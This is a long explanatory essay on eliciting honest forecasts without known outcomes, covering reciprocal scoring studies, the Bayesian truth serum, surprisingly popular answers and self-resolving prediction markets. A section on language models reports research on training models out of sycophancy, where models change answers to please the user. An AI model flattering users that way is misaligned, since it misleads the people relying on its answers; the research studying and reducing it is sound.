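Karger and colleagues compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021 they surveyed people through Prolific, an online recruitment service, and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed checks or gave illogical answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. For each, they gave five values that they thought the result had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

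The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups and had 17 superforecasters answer the same questions:

| Group | People | Basis for the $100 prizes | Median error, central figure | Median error, all five figures | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | A lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
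| Brier | 423 | Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Closeness to the outcome | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The errors are squared and then measured relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so a lower number is better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raise its average error.

On the main measure, the central figure, the reciprocal group did clearly better than the control group (p = 0.001) and not detectably worse than the Brier group (p = 0.40). The two scored groups also spent about the same amount of time and consulted a similar number of sources. These results are encouraging, especially since only five people in each group could win $100, an average of about $1.17 per participant. However, the standard errors were about 0.05 for each group, so the study could easily have missed a real difference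 of 0.1 between the reciprocal and Brier groups, which is more than half of the Brier group's lead over the control group.

The secondary measure adds up the squared distances between the outcome and each of the five figures. The reciprocal group did slightly but significantly worse on it than the Brier group (p = 0.03). This may not mean that its forecasts were worse, because the measure penalises wide ranges even when people have good reason to be unsure. Judging by the median answers, the reciprocal group gave wider ranges than the Brier group on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ranges on the other two.

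Lehmann's objection is more serious. The participants were predicting superforecasters, whose prizes depended on what actually happened, rather than people like themselves who were predicting them in return. The instructions called superforecasters very accurate and said that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Someone who believed this had nearly the same reason to be honest as someone in the Brier group. The instructions also said that the superforecasters would be scored on matching each other, which was untrue.

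The experiment is therefore closer to a test of proxy scoring. It shows that ordinary people will work about as hard to predict a trusted panel as to predict the outcome, but not what happens when two panels have only each other to predict. The choice of forecasters also mattered more than the choice of reward, since the superforecasters' lead over the reciprocal group was about twice the reciprocal group's lead over the control group.

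### Thirteen pandemic policies

Karger and colleagues used two panels in their second study, on questions that nobody can resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They then estimated how many would die if the government immediately adopted any one of eleven policies or either of two bundles of policies. The forecasters had two weeks. They worked alone for the first four days, then shared their reasoning with their own team.

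The teams ranked the policies similarly by how many lives they would save in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They put a bundle of three policies first: a mask mandate, a three-week stay-at-home order and free masks for everyone. The median forecaster expected the bundle to save 48,000 lives, fewer than the total of about 65,000 for the three policies separately, because their effects would overlap. A $20 billion prize for a vaccine came last, with no lives expected to be saved that year.

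Some of this agreement was bound to occur, because any consistent team will rank the bundle above each of its three parts, and a ban on gatherings of more than 10 people above a ban on gatherings of more than 50. The study also had no comparison group that answered the same questions without reciprocal scoring, so it can't show that the scoring produced the agreement.

Because the government didn't suddenly adopt these policies, we can compare the baseline forecasts with what happened. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. The forecasters did much worse for 2021. Their median forecast was 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September. They had put the chance of more than 300,000 deaths in the whole year at only 5%.

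The forecasters' ranking of policies could still be right. If each policy prevents a fixed share of deaths, a higher death toll makes all of them more valuable without changing their order. A later study of 114 areas in Europe supports parts of the ranking. It found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities.

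However, they also ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues note that the order in their question was stricter than most in the United States. Astral Codex Ten suggests another explanation, that researchers measured what an order adds to existing restrictions, while the forecasters counted its total effect.

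Afterwards, 19 of the forecasters completed an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. Seven said they had sometimes given reports that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Five thought they could spot patterns in how people would answer, four expected the other team to be biased, and three thought they had information that the other team lacked.

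These answers fit the calculation about shared starting points quite well. Most people answered honestly even though it might have cost them money, and the rest mostly shifted their answers toward what they expected others to say. Karger and colleagues regard the 15% as minimal. But it is an average of what people were willing to admit, and the shifts could matter a lot if they were all in the same direction.

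### What two teams can agree on

Suppose each team's median equals the truth, plus an error b that both teams share, plus an error of its own, u₁ or u₂. The difference between the teams is then

(θ + b + u₁) − (θ + b + u₂) = u₁ − u₂.

The shared error, b, has disappeared, so close agreement is evidence that the teams' separate errors are small, but not evidence about the size of b. The forecasts for 2021 may well have had a large shared error, since the pooled group missed so badly.

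Teams can share an error without any contact. When Scott Alexander looked into the effects of pandemic policies, he concluded that one paper, by Brauner and colleagues, was clearly the best. Two teams could each find that paper and report its results. They would agree with each other and with the published research, but their agreement would amount to only one piece of evidence. An organiser should therefore ask each team to list the sources that influenced it most, then check how much the lists overlap.

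Disagreement is more informative, because two different medians can't both be right. According to Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could earn money by guessing what others would guess, and the experts' median forecast of human extinction from AI was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Someone paid to predict the experts should therefore say about 3%, but about 0.38% if paid to predict the superforecasters, so the choice of reference panel largely determines the answer to such a question.

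If the organiser knows that a field is divided, it may be better to make the division explicit. Karger and colleagues describe a variant by Scoblic and colleagues, who identified four schools of thought about China and proposed asking forecasters to predict what each would say. This rewards forecasters for understanding all four schools and prevents a single median from hiding the dispute, though it doesn't show which school is right.

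### Finding skilled forecasters sooner

Comparing forecasters with each other may be more useful for choosing panel members than for answering a distant question. *The forecasting proficiency test* suggests this comparison as a quick way to identify capable forecasters without waiting for questions to resolve.

A track record takes many resolved questions to build, partly because a single outcome is a noisy test. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a careful forecaster says 70% while a rash one says 100%. The rash forecaster gets the better Brier score whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. If the organiser instead scores both by their squared distance from a good crowd's forecast of 68%, the careful forecaster's penalty is 0.0004 and the rash one's is 0.1024. The organiser can then rank them correctly on the first question, before anyone knows the outcome.

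*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* tested this idea with simulations and with 894 people, who made forecasts and also predicted what others would forecast. In both, scores based on other people's forecasts identified skill more efficiently than scores based on outcomes. But a forecaster who is right when the crowd is wrong gets a bad score. An organiser who chose a whole panel this way would tend to exclude the people most likely to notice a shared mistake. A few places should therefore go to people who often disagree with the crowd but have good records on resolved questions.

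Once a panel has been chosen, the organiser can also ask each member what they believe about a distant event and what they think the other team's median will be. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues recommend asking both questions whenever the outcome is years away. The organiser can pay for the second answer immediately but must rely on goodwill for the first. If most members of both teams privately put the probability at 10% but predict that the other team will say 3%, the organiser learns that the teams have misjudged each other and that 3% would be the wrong figure to publish. The Bayesian truth serum uses a similar pair of answers but also makes the reward depend on the first.

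## The Bayesian truth serum and its relatives

The Bayesian truth serum asks each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) designed the method for questions whose true answers nobody can look up, and showed that honest answers can earn the highest reward even for people who think they hold a minority view. The method suits opinions and private facts, but an organiser can also use it for a forecast about 2100 by offering a short list of possible answers.

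### Scoring the answer and the prediction

Suppose a survey asks biologists whether a pandemic is more likely than not to kill 100 million people by 2100. Each biologist answers yes or no, and predicts what percentage of the others will say yes. Someone who gives answer k receives

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

The first part, the information score, compares x̄ₖ, the share of respondents who gave answer k, with ȳₖ, the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) The second part, the prediction score, adds up a term for every possible answer j, where yⱼ is this person's own prediction of the share giving that answer. The organiser chooses the positive weight α.

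Say 30% of the biologists answer yes, while the average predictions were 20% yes and 80% no. Then "yes" has an information score of ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.41 and "no" has ln(0.7/0.8) ≈ −0.13, so the minority gets the higher score. A biologist who predicted 25% yes has a prediction score of

0.3 ln(0.25/0.3) + 0.7 ln(0.75/0.7) ≈ −0.006.

A perfect prediction would have scored zero, and a prediction of 5% would have scored −0.32. A prediction of 0% can make the scores infinite, so the survey form should not accept anything below 1%.

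### Why a minority expects others to underestimate it

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose each biologist starts with the same expectation about her colleagues, as if she had already heard five of their answers, one yes and four no. She then counts her own opinion as a sixth. A biologist who thinks "yes" has two yeses out of six, so she expects 33% of the others to say yes. One who thinks "no" has one out of six, so she expects 17% to say yes.

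The biologist who thinks "yes" can work out that most of her colleagues will predict 17%, so she expects the average prediction to be about 21%. Her own best estimate is 33%. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than predicted, even though she also expects to be outnumbered two to one. A colleague who thinks "no" reasons the same way and expects 83% to say no, against an average prediction of about 80%. In a large group, their expected information scores are:

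| What she believes | If she answers "yes" | If she answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.28 | −0.19 |
| No | −0.61 | 0.02 |

Each does best by being honest. A scheme that paid for the most common answer, as output agreement does, would have pushed the first biologist to say "no".

People do seem to reason in roughly this way. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) cites a 1977 experiment in which researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Students who were willing expected more of the others to be willing than unwilling students did. This is reasonable for someone with little other information, though psychologists first treated it as a bias.

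### What the proof needs

As with other kinds of peer prediction, honesty is a respondent's best strategy only if the others are honest too. The proof also needs a common prior, a large number of respondents and a fixed list of answers.

If everyone starts from the same beliefs (the common prior) and learns only from their own opinion, all those who answer "yes" should make the same prediction. An organiser can check whether they do. Weaver and Prelec concede that the predictions of like-minded people vary considerably in practice. Lehmann found no study that had reported running this check, although the method always collects the data needed. The common-prior assumption fails badly for a contrarian who knows that she usually disagrees with her colleagues, because she learns nothing about their opinions from her own.

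The required group size depends on the respondents' shared beliefs, so nobody can say in advance what it is. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give a case in which three people are too few. To illustrate, suppose there is a 70% chance that a past policy worked. Each evaluator has an 80% chance of finding signs of success if it did and a 10% chance if it didn't. An evaluator who finds such signs should think it 76% likely that the next one will too, while one who doesn't should think it 34% likely. With three evaluators, one who found signs of success expects a score of −0.45 for reporting them and +0.30 for denying them. In a large group, the same evaluator expects a higher score for being honest.

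The fixed list of answers is awkward for forecasts, which are usually numbers. Lehmann describes a study by Zhou and colleagues (2019) that asked experts to choose among seven ranges for future energy prices. For the price of oil in Australia, experts who forecast a rise of 11–25% or more than 50% received high scores, while those who forecast 26–50% received a negative score. Lehmann takes this as a sign that the assumptions had failed. The formula treats the ranges as unrelated labels, so a forecast can score worse than both of its neighbours.

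When α = 1, the method also fails to reward effort, because respondents' scores add up to zero whatever they report. If everyone answers "yes" and predicts 100% yes, each person gets zero. An honest group also averages zero, but its members had to do the research. The organiser can fix this by setting α below 1, which gives predictions less weight. In the example with 30% yes, the average information score is 0.028 and the average prediction score is −0.028, so setting α to 0.5 leaves honest respondents 0.014 better off on average than a group that all give the same answer. No choice of α makes an honest group score higher than one that swaps "yes" and "no", because the formula gives the same scores when the labels are swapped. But respondents are unlikely to do this without talking to each other.

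### Relatives with other requirements

Several related schemes drop one of these requirements, usually at the cost of adding another:

| Scheme | Fewest people | Answers | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | A large, unknown number | Any fixed list | Predictions of others' answers |
| Original peer prediction | 2 | Any fixed list | An organiser who knows the common prior |
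| Robust truth serum | 3 | Yes or no | Predictions of others' answers |
| Bayesian market | 4 | Yes or no | An organiser who subsidises trades |
| Multi-question schemes | 2 | Depends on the scheme | Several similar questions for each person |

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original peer prediction scheme in 2005. Respondents only give an answer. The organiser uses it to forecast the next person's answer and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. For example, the organiser might treat an evaluator's report of success as a forecast that the next evaluator has a 76% chance of reporting success too. Under the Brier score, an evaluator who found success then expects a penalty of 0.18 for reporting it and 0.36 for denying it. However, if all the evaluators agree to report success regardless of what they find, each gets a penalty of only 0.06. Lehmann cites an experiment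 by Gao and colleagues (2014) in which players quickly learned to coordinate in similar ways. An organiser who is wrong about the common prior will also calculate the wrong rewards.

The robust truth serum of Witkowski and Parkes doesn't require the organiser to know the prior. It uses one person's answer to adjust a second person's prediction, then scores the adjusted prediction against a third person's answer. Suppose the second evaluator found no success and predicts that 34% of evaluators will report it. The organiser raises the 34% to 68% if the first evaluator reports success and lowers it to zero if she reports failure. The size of the shift is the prediction or its distance from 100%, whichever is smaller. An evaluator who found success wants the figure to move up, since she has evidence that the second person lacked. On a scale from 0 to 1, her expected score is 0.79 if she is honest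 and 0.66 if she lies. Nobody ever has to pay a penalty. Radanovic and Faltings extended the idea to more than two answers in 2013.

A Bayesian market replaces the formula with a bet. *Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) describes an asset whose value is the share of people who answer "yes". After everyone has answered, the organiser draws a random price. Those who said "yes" can buy the asset at that price, and those who said "no" can sell it. All trades are with the organiser, who trades with either group only if most people in the other group also want to trade.

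If the asset pays $100 when everyone says yes, the biologists who think "yes" expect it to be worth $33 and those who think "no" expect $17. Both groups want to trade only when the price is between these figures. A biologist who thinks "no" has nothing to gain by pretending otherwise, since she would pay more than $17 for an asset she expects to be worth $17. If everyone gives the same answer, there is no one to trade with, so no one earns anything.

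However, the reward is small when one person's opinion is only weak evidence of other people's. An honest biologist's expected profit is half the square of the gap between the two expectations, or about $1.39 on this $100 asset. Baillon suggests using such markets for opinions about the very long-term effects of climate change, but $1.39 is too little to pay for much research. Baillon also warns that mixing experts and non-experts on a panel breaks the assumptions, because an expert and a layperson who both answer "yes" then have different beliefs about the others' answers.

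Multi-question schemes reward honest answers more than uninformative ones. In a simple version of an idea that Dasgupta and Ghosh published in 2013, two people gain a point when their answers to the same question match and lose a point when their answers to two different questions match. If honest evaluators assess many policies like the one above, they agree about the same policy 72% of the time and about two different policies 52% of the time, so they earn 0.21 points on average. Evaluators who always say "success" gain a point and lose a point every time, so they earn nothing. More general schemes can require many questions; according to Lehmann, one family needs 20 per person when each question has ten possible answers. Such schemes could work for a panel that assesses twenty similar policies, but not for a single question about 2100.

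Choice-matching adds a second question that will resolve, so it pairs well with the proxies discussed earlier. Respondents earn money for their own accuracy on that question and for the accuracy of others who gave the same answer to the unresolvable one. In Lehmann's example, the unresolvable question is how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100, and the second is whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Someone sceptical about fusion in 2100 will expect fellow sceptics to be right about 2030, so she has a reason to answer the 2100 question honestly and be grouped with them.

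This fails if people disagree about how the two questions are related. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022) asked Warsaw residents what they would pay for new solar panels, and paired this with a question about spending on reforestation. Only 54% thought that people who would pay more for one would also pay more for the other, and up to 25% thought the opposite.

### Testing the scoring or the promise

Most tests of the truth serum measure whether it reduces exaggeration. Weaver and Prelec gave people a list of names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. They told one group that a scoring method published in *Science* rewards honest answers, and that the top third of scorers would win $25. The comparison group had the same chance of winning $25 in a lottery. Some participants also earned money for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason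 to lie.

In another experiment, Weaver and Prelec asked people to vote on donating $4 each to a US arts agency. Some votes were real and others hypothetical. Lehmann summarises a similar test that Barrage and Lee (2010) ran with students.

| Share of people or answers | Comparison group | Truth serum | Real money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed to recognise invented names | 20% | 14% | |
| Same, when paid 10 cents a name | 42% | 14% | |
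| Same, when paid 15 cents a name; comparison group signed an oath to be honest | 52% | 21% | |
| Voted to donate $4 (Weaver and Prelec) | 76% | 47% | 44% |
| Voted to donate (Barrage and Lee) | 81% | 66% | 40% |

The results for invented names are strong and consistent, but the voting results are less certain. Weaver and Prelec's vote had only 114 participants in four groups, so the agreement between 47% and 44% could be partly luck. In Barrage and Lee's study, the serum left most of the exaggeration in place and did no better than warning people that hypothetical answers tend to be too generous. The serum also affected only women and participants without experience of such studies.

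Other studies found smaller effects or none. Frank and colleagues (2017) asked people to flip coins and roll dice, and paid them more for reporting heads and high numbers. Telling them about the serum reduced cheating, but showing them their scores during the task added little. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) asked about health, well-being and knowledge of languages, and found no difference in answers between the serum and a flat fee. When the form had one answer preselected, people under the serum were slightly less likely to leave it unchanged.

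The studies most similar to a survey of expert opinion also have mixed results. Schoenegger reported that the serum changed people's answers to four of seven philosophical questions, on subjects such as free will and torture. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen repeated the experiment with 706 people and found no significant effect on any of the seven questions. Their study was too small to rule out weak effects, and one result missed the significance threshold by less than 0.00001. Nobody knows which answers to such questions are honest, so even a clear change would not have shown that the serum improved them.

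Lehmann's more basic objection is that, in nearly all of these studies, researchers told participants that honesty would pay best but didn't explain the scoring. Participants who believed this would have behaved the same way if the researchers had made up the scores. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and compares it to hooking people up to a fake lie detector. The assurance isn't quite true, since honesty pays best only if others are honest and the scoring method's assumptions hold. Respondents who find this out may stop trusting the organiser.

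One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments avoids the objection. Its 27 participants were told nothing about honesty, only that their pay would depend on their own answers and those of earlier respondents. After each answer they saw what they had earned. By the last quarter of the survey, they claimed to recognise significantly fewer invented names than an ordinary group had. But their payments came from fixed scores that an earlier group had produced after being told to be honest, so claiming to recognise an invented name lost money however the 27 answered. The experiment therefore shows that people learn from payments, but not that a group would become honest if its members' pay depended on each other's answers.

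Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2022) ran a better test of the incentives, using a version of the Bayesian market. Participants had to guess which of two boxes of marbles was the "true" one, and could draw a marble from the true box as a clue if they first did an unpaid task. The researchers explained the payments in full and did not suggest that honest answers would earn more. People in the market did more of these tasks than people on a flat fee, but fewer than people who were paid for guessing correctly. So rewards based on other people's answers can motivate some research, at least in a simple game.

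An organiser can tell respondents that honest answers should earn the most if other people are honest too, and offer the formula to anyone who wants it. The organiser should also collect each person's answer before asking them to predict other people's, because Schoenegger and Verheyen found weak evidence that thinking about others' answers changes one's own.

### Honest but mistaken

In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, 54% of participants scored with the serum claimed to recognise "interjunction", an invented grammatical term, and 43% claimed to know a third *Sister Act* film that was never made. Weaver and Prelec think many of them sincerely confused these with "interjection" and the two real films. The serum had little effect on such answers because it rewards people for saying what they believe.

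*Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) shows that the serum's scores rank people by how much probability they gave to the true state of the world if everyone is honest and shares a common prior, and the group is infinitely large.

Suppose the policy worked, so 80% of a very large group of evaluators find signs of success. Those who find them put the probability that it worked at 94.9%, and the others put it at 34.1%. With α = 1, the first group's total score is 0.20 and the second group's is −0.82. The difference of 1.02 equals ln(94.9/34.1). If the policy had failed, the second group would have scored higher. The organiser can therefore tell which group is better informed without observing whether the policy worked.

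This is possible only because the evaluators know that 80% of them will find success if the policy worked and 10% if it didn't. The organiser can infer these percentages from their predictions and compare them with the actual share. For a question about 2100, experts would have to know how many of their colleagues would be worried if the world were heading for catastrophe and how many if it were safe. It is hard to see how they could learn this, since nobody has observed many worlds of either kind.

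### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017 Prelec, Seung and McCoy turned this idea into a rule for combining answers. The organiser chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if another answer is more popular overall.

A standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is more famous. Suppose 65% of people say yes and expect 85% to agree with them. The other 35% know the answer but realise that many people don't, so they expect 70% to say yes. On average, people predict that about 80% will say yes. Since only 65% do, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and the rule correctly chooses it over the majority answer.

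Lehmann reports that Prelec, Seung and McCoy found their rule to be right more often than majority voting or confidence-weighted voting. But Lehmann also notes that no serious forecasting project would use majority voting, and that the study didn't ask for probabilities. Wilkening and colleagues (2022) replicated the original results, but in their own experiment the rule did not significantly beat majority voting. Other tests on sports forecasts also found little or no gain, although their participants were barely better than chance, so there was little knowledge to extract.

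The rule does better when some people know the answer. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026), in *SP-Rank*, had 1,152 people rank countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. They combined the answers into one ranking and scored how well it matched the true one, with 1 being a perfect match. In one version of the task, where people ranked four items at a time, also using their predictions of the most common ranking raised the score from 0.40 to 0.62. With another way of combining the same answers, it rose from 0.13 to 0.54.

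The rule can also favour a small group that is wrong. Suppose 5% of people believe that the Moon landings were fake. They predict that 20% of people will agree with them, while everyone else predicts 3%. The average prediction is just under 4%, so "fake" is surprisingly popular and the rule chooses it. As with Harrisburg, the minority knows that it is outnumbered, but the people who think the landings were fake have no knowledge that the majority lacks. An organiser who gets a surprising result should therefore ask the minority for its reasons before accepting its answer.

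A similar correction exists for numerical forecasts. Palley and Soll (2019) ask each person for an estimate and a prediction of the average estimate, to find out how much of their information is shared. In the pandemic example from reciprocal scoring, everyone's starting estimate is 300 million deaths. If their research points on average to the true figure of 500 million, their honest estimates average 400 million and their predictions of that average are 350 million. The gap of 50 million shows that the shared starting point is still keeping the estimates too low. Because the research in this example is as reliable as the starting estimate, adding twice the gap to the average estimate gives the true 500 million.

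In practice the organiser has to estimate the right multiple, and everyone's research may share an error that the correction cannot remove. Palley and Soll's formulas worked well on coin-tossing problems designed to fit the theory. They helped less when students guessed grocery prices, and reduced the error of basketball forecasts by only about 1%.

### Peer prediction for language models

Language models are convenient respondents because they can answer the same question many times. Developers also need ways to reward a model for honesty on questions they don't know the answer to.

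In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the truth serum to train models not to change their answers to please the user. They added a statement of the user's opinion to each of 800 true-or-false questions and sampled 64 responses per question from the same model. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". Without using the correct answers, they scored the 64 responses against each other with the serum's formula, then adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

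They then asked the model 100 new questions, each with and without the user's opinion. Stating the opinion changed 23% of the answers before training and 4% afterwards. The model's accuracy when given the opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Training the same model directly on correct answers reduced the changes to 5%, so the serum worked about as well without needing those answers. A simpler method that also uses correct answers reduced them to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation.

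These figures come from one run on a small model with 3 billion parameters. Mytsyk and colleagues also tried four other small models. Three of them barely changed on this test, though one of those three had given in to the user only 10% of the time to begin with. All five models improved on a separate test with repeated pressure from the user, three of them significantly.

It is also unclear why the training worked. Using the prediction score alone reduced the changes nearly as much as the full formula, although that score doesn't depend on the answer the model gives. The robust truth serum has a stronger guarantee for small groups, but it produced no significant improvement. A scheme with a weaker guarantee, which gives larger rewards for matching on rare answers, did about as well as the original. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes from the extra reward for rarer answers.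 If so, the theory of honest equilibria doesn't explain the result, and a scheme with stronger guarantees won't necessarily train a better model.

Sixty-four responses from the same model and prompt satisfy the common prior assumption almost automatically, which no human panel does. Each is also generated without access to the others. But training changes all of them together, so they can all drift to a single answer. This happened when Mytsyk and colleagues left out the prediction score. The model began giving the same answer with and without the user's opinion, which looked like perfect resistance to pressure until the researchers checked its accuracy.

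The responses also share the model's errors. Sampling 64 of them can show how confident the model is, but not whether it is mistaken. Mytsyk and colleagues say that their reward pushes a model toward what it already believes, and would preserve the error if that belief were false. An organiser who samples one model's forecasts for the year 2100 should therefore count them as one opinion.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scored answers by how well they helped to predict other models' answers. It compared the versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using a different model with only 7 billion parameters as the judge. Across 85 subjects, the larger versions received higher scores on average, and scores tended to be higher in subjects where the answers were more accurate. So a weak judge could be used to identify better answers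 than it could probably have written. The researchers could check accuracy because the questions had known answers. Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and on questions about the distant future, models that learned from much the same text may agree because they all learned the same mistaken forecasts.

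## Markets and chains settled by later forecasts

The truth serum and similar methods compare answers from people who can't see each other's answers. If people answer in turn instead, each can learn from everyone before them, so the last person should know the most. A self-resolving market pays the others according to that person's forecast, or the closing price, instead of the outcome. An organiser could run one this month on whether pandemics will kill 100 million people by 2100, and pay everyone when it closes.

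### Paying by the closing price

The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz proposed markets of this kind in the 2007 book *Predictocracy*. In the simplest version, people trade as in any prediction market, but each contract pays the closing price. Someone who buys at $0.30 earns $0.15 if the market closes at $0.45, whatever happens in 2100.

Peter McCluskey, who writes Bayesian Investor Blog, objected in 2008 that such markets are not grounded in observed results, and called their openness to manipulation a "probably fatal flaw". In an ordinary market, someone who pushes the price to a silly level loses money once the outcome is known, and informed traders profit by correcting it. In a self-resolving market, informed traders can't count on being proved right, so they may have to go along with the silly price. McCluskey's *Predictocracy (part 2)* (2008) adds that agencies running such markets might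 word the questions to their own advantage.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) defend the idea in *Self-resolving information markets*. They accept that traders have to guess what other traders will do, as in Keynes's description of the stock market as a contest to predict average opinion. But they argue that the question itself is the only thing all traders are sure to have in common, so traders may settle on the convention of taking it at face value and trade on the evidence as if the truth would come out.

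Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams tested this in July 2017 with six people. In each of ten rounds, they randomly split the six into two markets of three and asked both to estimate the chance of drawing a black ball from a virtual urn. Participants received five samples from the urn, a minute apart. One market paid according to the true share of black balls and the other according to its own closing price. Both closed at an unannounced random time one to two minutes after the last sample.

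The self-resolving markets had an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.033 for the traditional ones. Most of this difference comes from a single round in which the traditional market closed at 72% when the true share was 28%. Without that round, the errors are 0.013 and 0.014. The paired markets' closing prices differed by 14 percentage points on average.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that ten pairs of markets are too few to detect real differences in behaviour. Only four of the six participants could clearly explain afterwards how the two markets paid. The instructions also described the closing price as the market's judgement in light of the samples, which may have prompted people to take the question at face value. In a follow-up experiment, Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) found that matching markets were practically equivalent in accuracy and moved together significantly more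 than randomly paired ones.

People can trade sensibly in a self-resolving market when nothing is at stake except the reward. Nobody in the 2017 experiment cared how many black balls were in the urn, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams concede that the slightest sign of manipulation might undo the convention.

### A final forecaster who cannot know it

A more careful design comes from Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. It works as follows:

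1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a probability once.
2. After every report, the market stops with a fixed probability.
3. When it stops, the organiser scores the earlier forecasters against the final forecast.
4. The last k forecasters, including the final one, receive a flat fee instead.

A forecaster who reports q, when the previous forecast was q₀ and the final one turns out to be r, earns

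r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

A forecaster's reward is the amount by which her forecast improves on the previous one in cross-entropy, a version of the logarithmic score that uses a probability (here, the final forecast) in place of the outcome. Suppose the reward is in units of $100 and she moves the market from 40% to 60%. She earns $24 if the final forecast is 80%, and loses $16 if it is 30%.

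The random stop is meant to prevent manipulation by the last forecaster. Brown and McCormick (2026) point out in *Carroll Mechanisms* that this person is extremely powerful, because everyone else's pay depends on their report. But forecasters can't tell whether they are last until it is too late to exploit the position.

Paying for improvement also makes the uninformative equilibrium unattractive. If everyone repeats the same forecast, nobody after the first improves on it, so the scored forecasters earn nothing, whereas Ines and Tom earned the most by always giving the same answer.

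The rewards for improvement are not large, however. The scores of intermediate forecasts cancel in the total, which depends only on where the market started and ended. A market that starts at 50% pays out at most $69 in these rewards per $100 unit, however many people take part. To pay 50 scored forecasters an average of $50 each, the organiser would need a unit of at least $3,600, and would have to pay the flat fees as well.

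Srinivasan and colleagues also consider paying people sooner by scoring each forecast against the one made k steps later. But if k is even, forecasters can alternate between 0% and 100%, so that each forecast reverses the previous one and matches the one it is scored against. Under the formula, they would all earn infinite rewards. Scoring everyone against a single final forecast limits how much the organiser can lose.

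### Two ways to profit from a false report

A forecaster does best by reporting the final forecast she expects. If she is honest and the final forecaster takes her report into account, that expected forecast equals her own belief, because she expects the changes caused by later evidence to average out to zero. But she may be able to change the final forecast by lying.

In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market stands at 50% and a forecaster's evidence lowers her estimate to 49%. Everyone knows that her evidence could instead have raised it to 99%. The next forecaster is the last and has almost no evidence of her own. On the $100 scale, an honest report earns the first forecaster about 2 cents. If she claims 99%, the next forecaster believes her and also says about 99%, so the lie earns $64. If her pay had depended on the true outcome instead of the final forecast, the same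 lie would have cost her $166 on average.

The organiser could prevent this by hiding her report, for example by taking the final forecast from a separate market. But she would then have a reason to move her report toward the starting estimate, as in reciprocal scoring. Suppose both markets start at 50%, and she has one piece of evidence that is right 70% of the time and points to "yes", so she believes 70%. If the final forecaster in the other market has only one such piece of evidence, she should expect a forecast of 53% on average, and report that.

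Both temptations shrink as the final forecaster gains independent evidence that an earlier forecaster doesn't have. With enough of this evidence, the final forecast hardly depends on what the earlier forecaster reports and comes close to the truth. This is why the last k people aren't scored. Anyone who is scored then has at least k people after her, each adding something she didn't know.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove a limit on the pull, meaning the gap between her own belief and the final forecast she expects. If the final forecaster has k extra signals, or pieces of evidence, the pull is at most

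¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × Bᵏ.

Here η is the smallest chance of seeing any particular signal, whichever answer is true. B measures how alike the signals look under the two answers, with 1 meaning that they are useless. For a signal that is right 70% of the time, η is 0.3 and B is 2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.917. The limit is then 0.476 × 0.917ᵏ, which falls below one percentage point when k reaches 45. Weaker signals require many more people:

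| How often each signal is right | Signals needed for a pull below 1 point | Signals needed for a pull below 0.1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 16 |
| 80% | 21 | 31 |
| 70% | 45 | 71 |
| 60% | 149 | 262 |
| 55% | 461 | 919 |

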